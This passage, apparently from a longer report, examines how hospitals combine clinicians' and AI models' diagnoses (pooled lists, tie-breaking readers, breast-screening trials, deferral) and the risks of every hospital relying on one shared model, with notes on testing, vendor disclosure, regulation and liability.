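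Careless first entries would also distort the hospital's measurements. If clinicians put little effort into an answer they know they can revise, their unaided accuracy will look worse than it is, and the model will seem to help more than it does. To check, a hospital could withhold the model's answer on a random sample of cases and tell clinicians beforehand that they won't see it. If clinicians' first answers were much less accurate on the other cases than on this sample, those first answers would understate how well they can do alone.

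## What is gained by combining human and machine opinions formed separately?

A clinician who records a diagnosis before seeing the model's can still change it afterwards. A hospital can keep the two opinions independent by having the clinician and the model assess the patient separately, then combining their answers by a fixed rule. The rule might be to merge two ranked lists of diagnoses, to call in another clinician when the answers differ, or to investigate whenever either answer suggests disease. The clinician no longer makes the final decision, but the model's mistakes cannot alter the clinician's answer.

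### Pooling physicians and language models

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) merged lists of diagnoses for 2,133 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and trainees practise on descriptions of symptoms, history and test results. Physicians had given 40,762 answers, each either one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Llama 2 70B, Mistral Large and GPT-4) and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

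The physicians and models answered in free text, so software had to match different names for the same disease. It standardised the wording and looked for an exact match in SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary that lists synonyms under one code. This worked for 84% of the physicians' diagnoses and 78% of the models'. For the rest, a network trained on medical text assigned the code closest in meaning. When Zöller and colleagues tested this network on diagnoses that already had an exact match, it gave the same code 99.4% of the time. It may have made more mistakes on the others, which were presumably harder to match.

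Each diagnosis then received points from every member of the group that listed it:

score of a diagnosis = sum of (member's weight / rank the member gave it)

Suppose a physician, whose opinion has a weight of 1, lists a clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. A model, whose opinion has a weight of 1.5, lists pneumonia first and heart failure second. Dividing each weight by the diagnosis's rank gives pneumonia a score of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, the clot 1 and heart failure 0.75. Pneumonia, the model's first choice, leads the combined list, and the physician's first choice stays on it in second place.

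The researchers set the weights on one-fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. All members started with a weight of 1. When the measure was whether an answer was right, a member who got a case right gained weight equal to the share of the group that got it wrong. In a group of five, a member who alone was right gained 0.8, and nobody gained weight if all five were right. The rule favours members who are right when others are wrong, much as Dudley and Eisenberg proposed for forecasts. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one because many had answered only a few cases.

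| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| One model | Four of the five models beat the average physician |
| All five models | Listed the right diagnosis in the top five more often than any single model, but ranked it first only about as often as the best one |
| Several physicians | Improved with each added physician, but by less each time |
| One physician and one model | Beat either alone |
| Several physicians with one or more models | Generally beat the same physicians without a model, and the same models without physicians |

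Replacing one physician in a group with either of the two best models, or with all five merged, also made the group more accurate. Adding a single physician improved the five merged models, even though they already did better than 85% of physicians. The pattern held in the five most common specialties and when medical students took the physicians' place.

### How often one side rescues the other

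Zöller and colleagues attribute these gains to the different errors that physicians and models make. The ranges below are for the five models. A miss means that the right diagnosis was not on the list.

| | One physician | Five physicians pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the physicians missed | 49% | 22% |
| Cases each model missed | 34–54% | 34–54% |
| Share of the model's misses that the physicians found | 30–38% | 55–65% |
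| Share of the physicians' misses that the model found | 31–51% | 17–32% |

A single physician found about a third of the diagnoses that a model missed. This is useful, but physicians found 51% of diagnoses overall, so their errors were not independent of the model's. These figures imply that a physician and the most accurate model both missed about 24% of cases, compared with 17% if their misses were unrelated. The correlation between their misses was about 0.3.

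When two models both ranked a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a physician and a model did when both were wrong. In a merged list, differing wrong diagnoses each get a few points, while the right one gets points from every physician or model that listed it. A group made only of models loses some of this advantage because its members more often make the same mistake.

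The comparison somewhat understates what physicians know. They could stop after one diagnosis, while the models were told to give five, so a physician may have considered a "missed" diagnosis without listing it. Editors also chose cases partly for their teaching value, which may have left out both very rare and routine diseases. Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper bound on what clinics could expect. They excluded cases with images, and whoever wrote each case had already done some of the clinician's work by selecting the relevant facts.

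The models are also old, since an earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, appeared in June 2024. Newer models probably make fewer errors, and nobody knows whether physicians would still find a third of them.

### A second clinician to break ties

A yes-or-no question, such as whether a mole is malignant, offers no lists to merge. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a rule in which a clinician and a model answer separately and a second clinician decides if they disagree. If clinicians are right with probability h and the model with probability m, and all their errors are unrelated, then:

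share right = hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The three terms cover cases where the first clinician and the model are both right, where only the first clinician is right and the second agrees with them, and where only the model is right and the second clinician agrees with it. In the invented hospital, where clinicians are right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the rule gives the right answer 92.8% of the time. Clinicians who judged first and then saw the model's answer were right 87.6% of the time. The rule needs a second clinician for the 26% of patients on whom the first clinician and the model disagree.

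Berger and colleagues simulated the rule on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements. Four were medical, covering skin lesions and colonoscopy, and the others included fake hotel reviews and doctored videos. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than people advised by the model, by an average of 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). When people also saw the model's reasons, the rule still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all of which involved people who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones.

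The comparison is not quite fair, because the rule used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised people worked alone. It also hides a loss on the cases that matter most in a monoculture.

| When the first person and the model disagreed | Advised person gave the right final answer | Second person gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 34% | 71% |
| Model wrong | 80% | 47% |

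The rule did best overall because the model was right 77% of the time. When the model was wrong, the rule was right 12 percentage points less often than advised people and 17 points less often than people working alone. People tend to struggle with the cases that the model gets wrong, so the second person sided with the model's mistake more often than not. If second clinicians did the same in the invented hospital, they would save only 38 of the 80 correct first diagnoses that the model contradicted, compared with 48 under the judge-first workflow.

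With this rule, a health system that used one model everywhere could therefore raise its average accuracy while giving more wrong answers to the patients on whom that model fails. But the people who received advice in these datasets were unusually reluctant to follow it, and in at least two of the ten datasets they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Clinicians who see the model's answer immediately may reject fewer of its mistakes.

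### Blind readers in breast screening

Many breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram, so an AI system can replace one of them with little change to the procedure. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that in Germany, the two radiologists meet a senior colleague if either finds something suspicious. The group then decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

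ScreenTrustCAD tested AI as a separate reader alongside two radiologists at a hospital in Stockholm. Managed Healthcare Executive (2023) reports that it covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 between April 2021 and June 2022, and screening found 269 cancers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not know the AI's results, and an image that only the AI flagged still went to the consensus discussion.

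Because two radiologists and the AI had all read every woman's images, the researchers could work out what any pair would have found. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist and the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% interval 0% to 9% more), and the AI alone found 2% fewer (7% fewer to 4% more). Eisemann and colleagues add that the pair with AI recalled 4% fewer women. All three readers together found more cancers than the usual two, but using all three doesn't save radiologists any time.

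These results show that a blind AI reader can replace one radiologist at this hospital without reducing the number of cancers found. They are weaker evidence that the change increases that number, since the interval's lower bound is zero.

### Correct opinions that arbitration overrules

If a programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged, it would recall too many healthy women. Arbitration prevents this, but it also dismisses some correct flags. An independent arbitrator gives the same result as the majority vote of three described earlier. If each of the three misses 10% of cancers and their misses are unrelated, the arbitrator dismisses a tenth of the cancers that only one reader flagged.

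The loss is worse when some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. In the earlier example, where one-tenth of cancers are hard, the arbitrator wrongly dismisses 38% of the cancers that only one reader flagged, and the programme does hardly better than a single reader.

In practice, arbitrators may not be independent. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes Danish screening, in which the arbitrator could see both earlier decisions and might have been the second reader. An arbitrator who has already cleared the images seems unlikely to assess the other reader's concern independently.

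Arbitrators may also treat a flag raised only by a machine differently from one raised only by a colleague. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found that among women recalled after the consensus discussion, cancer was more common when the AI had flagged the images than when a radiologist had. The AI's flags may have been more accurate. Or the radiologists in the discussion may have demanded stronger evidence before acting on a flag that no colleague had raised, in which case they probably dismissed some cancers that only the AI had detected. Following the women who were not recalled would help to show which explanation is right.

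### AI that sorts images and marks them

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, gave up blind reading to save radiologists more time. The AI system scored each woman's images from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share read by one radiologist at about 90%. The AI also marked suspicious areas, so the radiologists did not form their opinions independently of it.

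Among 105,915 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and cut the screen-reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. These come closest to a count of shared failures, because every reader, human or machine, cleared the woman, though some of the tumours were not yet visible at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer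 screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

The trial found 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This rules out the increase of 20% or more that the trial was designed to test for, but it does not establish a reduction, although there were also fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89).

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, so any extra cancer found at screening raises it, even one that would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed before the next round. Radiologists would have found some of them then,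 at a later stage, and others might never have caused harm.

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger but not randomised. It followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, and its 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they read the images. For the most suspicious 1.5%, the software showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the decision or keep it.

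| | ScreenTrustCAD | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Every woman's images read by two radiologists and AI | Randomised trial | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Women | 55,581 | 105,915 | 461,818 |
| Were first human readings blind to AI? | Yes | No | Partly: "normal" tags visible, alerts only after a judgement |
| Cancers found, compared with two radiologists without AI | 4% more (0% to 9% more), for one radiologist and AI | 29% more (9% to 51% more) | 18% more (6% to 31% more) |
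| Recalls | 4% fewer | 2.2% v 2.0% of women (interim) | 3.7% v 3.8% of women |
| Radiologists' workload | One first reading per woman instead of two | 44% lower | Not compared directly |

The table does not establish that blind reading finds fewer cancers, because the studies used different software and cut-offs. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against using its own pooled figure for three prospective studies, including MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, because they were designed to answer different questions. None of the three studies compared radiologists who saw the AI's output with radiologists who were paired with the same system but did not see its output.

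PRAIM's late alerts changed decisions more often than late advice did among the veterinary radiologists, who revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the model's. The German radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed. An alert that appears rarely and requires a response may be harder to dismiss than 33 answers on every image. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were cancers.

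The "normal" tag is more worrying, because it could discourage a careful search. In examinations that the software classified as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 women in the AI group (about 13 per 100,000) and 25 among 107,164 in the control group (about 23 per 100,000), where nobody saw the tag. But the numbers are small and the women were not randomly assigned to the groups. Radiologists also sent almost the same share of these examinations to a consensus discussion in both groups (5.2% and 5.1%), which suggests that the tag did not make them much less suspicious.

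PRAIM's overall result depends on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used Vara's viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, and the result held up in several checks. Some of the researchers work for Vara. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always progress, accounted for about 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, so better detection may again include some overdiagnosis.

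### One AI as every woman's second reader

When AI replaces one of the two radiologists throughout a breast-screening programme, every woman gets the same second reader. Suppose the AI and each radiologist miss 10% of cancers independently. Two radiologists, or one radiologist and the AI, would then miss 1% of cancers, or 100 in 10,000. If those 100 women return with images that look much the same, a new pair of radiologists would miss one of the cancers. A new radiologist paired with the AI would miss ten, because the AI would miss all 100 again. The programme's accuracy in any one round would not reveal this difference. The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, since a growing tumour usually changes the image.

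The same replacement also exposes the whole programme to one faulty update. If the AI stopped detecting cancers for a week, the programme would miss 10% of that week's cancers instead of 1%.

British evidence suggests that this kind of fault can occur even in good software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and found 17.7% more cancers. But when the researchers ran the system on 9,266 current cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they had to reset its threshold because the images or patients differed from the earlier ones. If a programme had already replaced its second radiologists with AI, an unnoticed shift of this kind would weaken one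 of the two readings of each mammogram.

Planned updates can also change which cancers a model flags. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the figure stayed at about 45%. The update helped mostly with cancers that people already caught. Toups and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial systems outside medicine. Under MASAI's rule, the top score decides who gets two radiologists, so an update would change who gets a second human reading in every hospital at once.

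The average results still give programmes a strong reason to adopt AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after introducing AI, compared with 7.0 before, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and workload fell by a third. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported reading. The market may also be narrow, since MASAI and the Danish study that described arbitration both used version 1.7 of Transpara.

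### Deferral

Under deferral, the model answers some cases alone and passes the rest to a clinician. The ideal rule compares their expected errors on the case at hand:

pass the case to the clinician if the clinician's expected error < the model's expected error

Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of the mammograms it scores near the middle of its range, and radiologists are wrong on 12% of the same images. A radiologist should read those images. When the score is very low, the model might be wrong in one case per 1,000 and radiologists in three, so the model should answer. A missed cancer should count for more than a false alarm in this comparison, and a hospital may also weigh the radiologist's time. The choice should depend on how both perform, not on the model's confidence alone, because the radiologist may be even less reliable on the cases that confuse the model.

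CoDoC, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, learned such a rule from past cases. It used the model's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis to identify the scores at which the clinician was more accurate than the model. Its tests used past records and did not affect any patient's care.

PRAIM is probably the closest thing to a later prospective test. Its design, which Eisemann and colleagues call "decision referral", follows earlier work by Leibig and colleagues, who found on past mammograms that dividing cases between AI and radiologists worked better than using either alone. But PRAIM's software relied only on its own confidence, not on the radiologists' likely error, and radiologists still read every examination.

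The researchers estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with the control group, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers, against 17.6% more in the actual study. The estimate assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images as carefully as before, although cancer would be more than twice as common among them.

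With deferral, the cases that the model keeps get no second opinion. If the model is confidently wrong about a patient, no clinician gets the chance to disagree, and every hospital with the same model would clear that patient. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared cases, but at the rate in PRAIM's AI group, they would have to read about 7,700 examinations to find one cancer.

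## What keeps health systems from running diverse models?

A hospital pays for its own software, but much of the benefit of choosing a different model from its neighbours goes to patients who visit more than one hospital. Even if each hospital chooses sensibly for itself, patients as a whole may therefore end up with less protection.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem

A related problem can arise in hiring even if the shared algorithm never breaks down. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that firms may hire weaker candidates when they all use the same algorithm than when each uses its own judgement, even if the algorithm is more accurate.

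In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking.

Suppose only one of three candidates is excellent. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm does better, with 70%, 15% and 15%. Both methods put the other two candidates in random order. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

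| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The excellent candidate then gets a job 85% of the time, compared with 88% if both firms had done their own ranking. A shared ranking leaves her out whenever the algorithm puts her last, while separate rankings let the second firm pick her even if the first has overlooked her. Her chance of getting a job is highest, at 91%, when only one firm uses the algorithm.

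The theorem shows that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off, provided that two conditions hold. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better, on average, if the firm that hired first used a less accurate ranking.

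Under these conditions, a firm hiring second would rather have its own ranking than an equally accurate copy of its rival's. If the rival already uses the algorithm, the firm will therefore adopt it only if it is clearly more accurate than the firm's own ranking. At the level of accuracy where the firm is indifferent, sharing the algorithm is worth exactly as much to it as keeping its own ranking while the rival uses the algorithm. But the firm would do better if the rival also used a less accurate ranking of its own, as both did before the algorithm existed. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that level, both firms therefore adopt it and end up worse off than they were before it existed.

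The loss from sharing one algorithm can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan put it at about 4% in a hiring example with three candidates. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. When two firms share an algorithm that is much more accurate than their own judgement, both gain. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect.

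Some of the theorem's assumptions fit hospitals well. Each hospital or hospital group chooses its own software, and a large vendor may supply the same model to all its customers. But the theorem depends on competition for candidates, and hospitals do not compete for correct diagnoses, so it does not apply directly to them.

Second opinions can produce a similar result even without competition. Suppose each hospital has its own model, every model misses 10% of cancers, and the models' errors are independent. A vendor then offers all the hospitals a model that misses 9%. Each hospital lowers its own miss rate by switching, but if they all switch, a patient with cancer who takes the same images to two hospitals has a 9% chance of a miss at both, up from 1%. If more than about 11% of these patients get a second reading elsewhere, the switch increases the total number of missed cancers. If the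 old models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, that threshold would be about 22%. A hospital comparing the accuracy of the two models would not detect this increase.

### The cost of each added model

Adding another model costs a hospital more than the licence. Technical staff have to connect it to the image archive or the patient record and display its results where clinicians will notice them. The hospital then has to test it on local patients. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 patients with the disease. In the invented screening programme, where one woman in 100 has cancer, that means about 14,000 mammograms with known outcomes.

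Each model also needs its own threshold. The score at which Epic's newer sepsis model caught 60% of cases differed widely between four health systems, and a hospital with two models would have to tune two thresholds. The hospital should also measure how often each pair of models fails on the same cases. Three models form three pairs and five form ten, so when a vendor updates one of five models, the hospital should recheck four pairs.

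Someone must also settle the models' disagreements. Two unrelated models as accurate as the one in the screening programme would disagree about roughly 960 of the 10,000 women. With a third such model, the three would not all agree about roughly 1,440.

Many of these costs are nearly as high for a small hospital as for a large one, so small hospitals pay more per patient. Healthcare Dive notes that governing and continually monitoring AI tools takes labour. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

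Using the record vendor's own model avoids much of the integration work. In Richwine and colleagues' analysis, hospitals with AI from their record vendor reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than other hospitals, after adjustment for size, finances and similar factors. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* found that hospitals with a leading record vendor were 20.6 percentage points more likely to use machine learning in the record. Neither result proves that hospitals choose models for convenience, but the easiest model to add is probably one that many other hospitals already have.

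### How many hospitals test the models they have

Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 79% of those had models from their electronic health record vendor. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger system.

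Local testing became more common the following year. The federal brief gives the following shares of hospitals that used predictive AI.

| Local check on all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% |

The brief's higher figure for 2024, 82% for accuracy, includes hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. Another 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested any. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks on most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of them on that many.

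These figures are approximate because only about half of the hospitals responded, with one person answering for each. They also cover only checks of individual models, not checks of how often two models fail together. A hospital that lacks the staff to test one model properly is unlikely to measure the failures it shares with a second. If it adds the second model anyway, clinicians may treat agreement between the two as confirmation without knowing how reliable that agreement is.

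### What vendors have to disclose

Even a hospital that can afford several models may find little real variety on sale. Products from different vendors may share an encoder, and their failures can overlap substantially even when the encoders differ. Building a model in-house does not necessarily avoid this. Richwine and colleagues think most AI that hospitals describe as self-developed is a modified commercial model, for example one with specially written prompts.

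American device rules do not yet give buyers a reliable way to find out. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's purpose, data and performance. The guidance is non-binding and still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finishing it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

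MedTech Dive reports that when a device maker builds on another firm's generative model, both the device maker and the FDA may find it difficult to learn how that model works. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) lists limited visibility into third-party foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products are built on) among the risks the agency identified.

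The paper proposes a "foundation model device master file". A device master file lets a supplier give the FDA confidential technical information that device makers can refer to in their applications without seeing it. Filing one for a foundation model would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is a request for comments, not guidance.

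Such files could show the FDA that ten products use the same model, which would help it trace a fault through all ten. But a hospital choosing between two of those products would not know that they share a model unless the agency or the vendors told it.

American law exempts some decision-support tools from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation. Under a January 2026 change described in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce device requirements against an otherwise exempt tool that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate. Vendors of these tools therefore have slightly less reason to show alternatives.

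The European Union's AI Act requires more documentation. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic software that needs outside certification, must record which third-party pretrained systems or tools they used and how. They prepare this record for regulators and certifying bodies, while hospitals receive instructions for use. Those instructions must cover matters such as accuracy and known risks, but the Act does not list the pretrained encoder among the required contents.

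### Approval, oversight and liability

Regulators generally assess one product at a time for a stated use. Two authorised products may each work as described, but the rule a hospital uses to combine them may be untested. If the hospital averages their scores, it creates a new diagnostic output, which a regulator may treat as a new device. Showing a clinician both answers separately is less likely to raise this problem. European law lets hospitals make devices for their own use, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

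Updates can also make a hospital's earlier test results unreliable. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that makers generally need further FDA approval to change a device that went through full premarket approval. They do not need it for changes that follow a plan the agency has already accepted, if the device remains safe and effective. This allows faster repairs, but an update that makes one model more accurate could also make its failures more like those of the hospital's second model, and the FDA does not review the two models together.

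The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it doesn't require clinicians to form their own judgement of a case before seeing the model's answer. Developers must design these systems so that people can disregard or override the output, and must help those people stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with suitable training and authority. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, but not in medicine. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices to August 2, 2028.

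Liability may also push hospitals towards a single model. American courts generally ask whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. If a hospital runs two models and the doctor follows the one that didn't flag a tumour, the patient's lawyer can show the jury the other model's written warning. If the hospital had run only the model the doctor followed, there would be no such record. A hospital may also find a widely used product easier to defend than an unusual combination.

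Responsibility is harder to assign when harm comes from how a hospital combines models. A new EU product liability directive, due to cover products sold from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so patients can claim against the maker of a defective model. But if two models each perform as their makers described, and the hospital's rule for choosing between their answers discards the correct one, each maker can blame the rule. Hospitals could reduce the uncertainty by writing down in advance who settles disagreements between models and by recording the reason for each decision, although this adds work.

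### The case for one model

Uniformity also has advantages. A fault in a shared model needs only one repair. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm rather than many interacting ones. The same may be true of diagnostic errors. Suppose 20 hospitals each see 5,000 patients a year, and their shared model has a fault that affects one patient in 5,000. If the hospitals pool their reports, they will have about 20 examples in a year. If each hospital's model had a different fault that was equally common, each fault would produce only about one example a year, which staff could dismiss as bad luck.

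These advantages depend on hospitals discovering the errors and acting on them, which can take years even when widespread use has produced plenty of data. Epic's first sepsis model had been in use for about three years before the critical Michigan test appeared, and many organisations were still running it three years after the second version came out.

The stronger argument for uniformity is that some models are better than others. If the best available model misses 10% of cancers and the next best misses 14%, giving each to half of a region's patients would miss two more of every 100 cancers than using the best model for everyone. The additional misses would be among patients who get the weaker model, most of whom will never have a second reading that might catch the cancer.

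A region could avoid much of this drawback by using the better model everywhere for first readings and keeping the other for second opinions. If the models' failures were unrelated, patients who sought a second opinion would have a 1.4% chance of a miss at both readings, and nobody would get a worse first reading. The region would still be exposed to a faulty update to the main model. An ensemble of the two might improve first readings further, as Hedden and Raghavan argue of ensembles generally, but patients would then need a third model for a second opinion.

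Jain and colleagues decide where diversity matters most by judging how severe each "bottleneck" is. Following the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, they consider how many people and opportunities it affects and how strictly it controls them. In medicine, a model that clears patients at every hospital without any human reading would be a severe bottleneck. A model that only adds a suggestion to two radiologists' readings would be much less severe, even if every hospital used it. A health system with money for one extra model should probably use it to check a model that clears patients without human readers.

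### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it could prevent | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of components | Buying near-copies by mistake | Negotiation with vendors | Does not measure shared failures |
| Buying two models for a region | Repeated errors at second opinions | A second licence and joint testing | A tender with one winner creates a regional monoculture |
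| A reserve model | Loss of service when the main model fails | Integration and upkeep of a second model | Staff must notice the fault before they can switch |
| Regular reading without AI | Clinicians getting out of practice | Clinicians' time | Does not correct the model |

Disclosure is the least expensive step, and hospitals don't have to wait for regulators to require it. A purchase contract could make the vendor name the encoder checkpoint, the training datasets and the source of the labels, and notify the hospital when any of these changes. Vendors may resist by citing trade secrets. A small hospital has little power to insist, but a group of hospitals would have more.

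Joint buying also makes proper testing affordable. If 12 hospitals each tested two models, they would run 24 validations. Together they could run two, followed by a smaller check of thresholds at each site. Pooling cases would also let them measure overlap much more precisely. The ten missed cancers in the invented screening programme left a plausible range of 24% to 76%. Twelve such programmes would supply 120, and if the second model missed 60 of them, the range would narrow to about 41% to 59%. The region could then send patients who want a second opinion to a hospital that uses the other model.

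A hospital that buys a reserve model and leaves it switched off may discover during an emergency that the model's threshold no longer suits the current scanners. Running the reserve in the background on every case, without showing its results to clinicians, would be safer. A sudden rise in disagreement between the reserve and the main model after an update would also be a warning sign. The reserve offers less protection if both models come from one vendor or share an encoder, because the same change could disable both.

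Reading images without AI helps clinicians stay in practice in case the model fails, and shows how accurate they are on their own. Patients can still benefit from the model if it checks the images afterwards. In one session in ten, for example, radiologists could record their findings before running the model, and a colleague could review any disagreement. It is not known how much unaided practice clinicians need, so a department would have to monitor whether their accuracy without AI declines.

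A small independent hospital could ask for disclosure and schedule sessions in which clinicians work unaided, without buying another product. A second model is probably worth its cost there only if a regional partner can share the testing. Otherwise, the hospital might do more for patients by spending the money on checking the model it already has.
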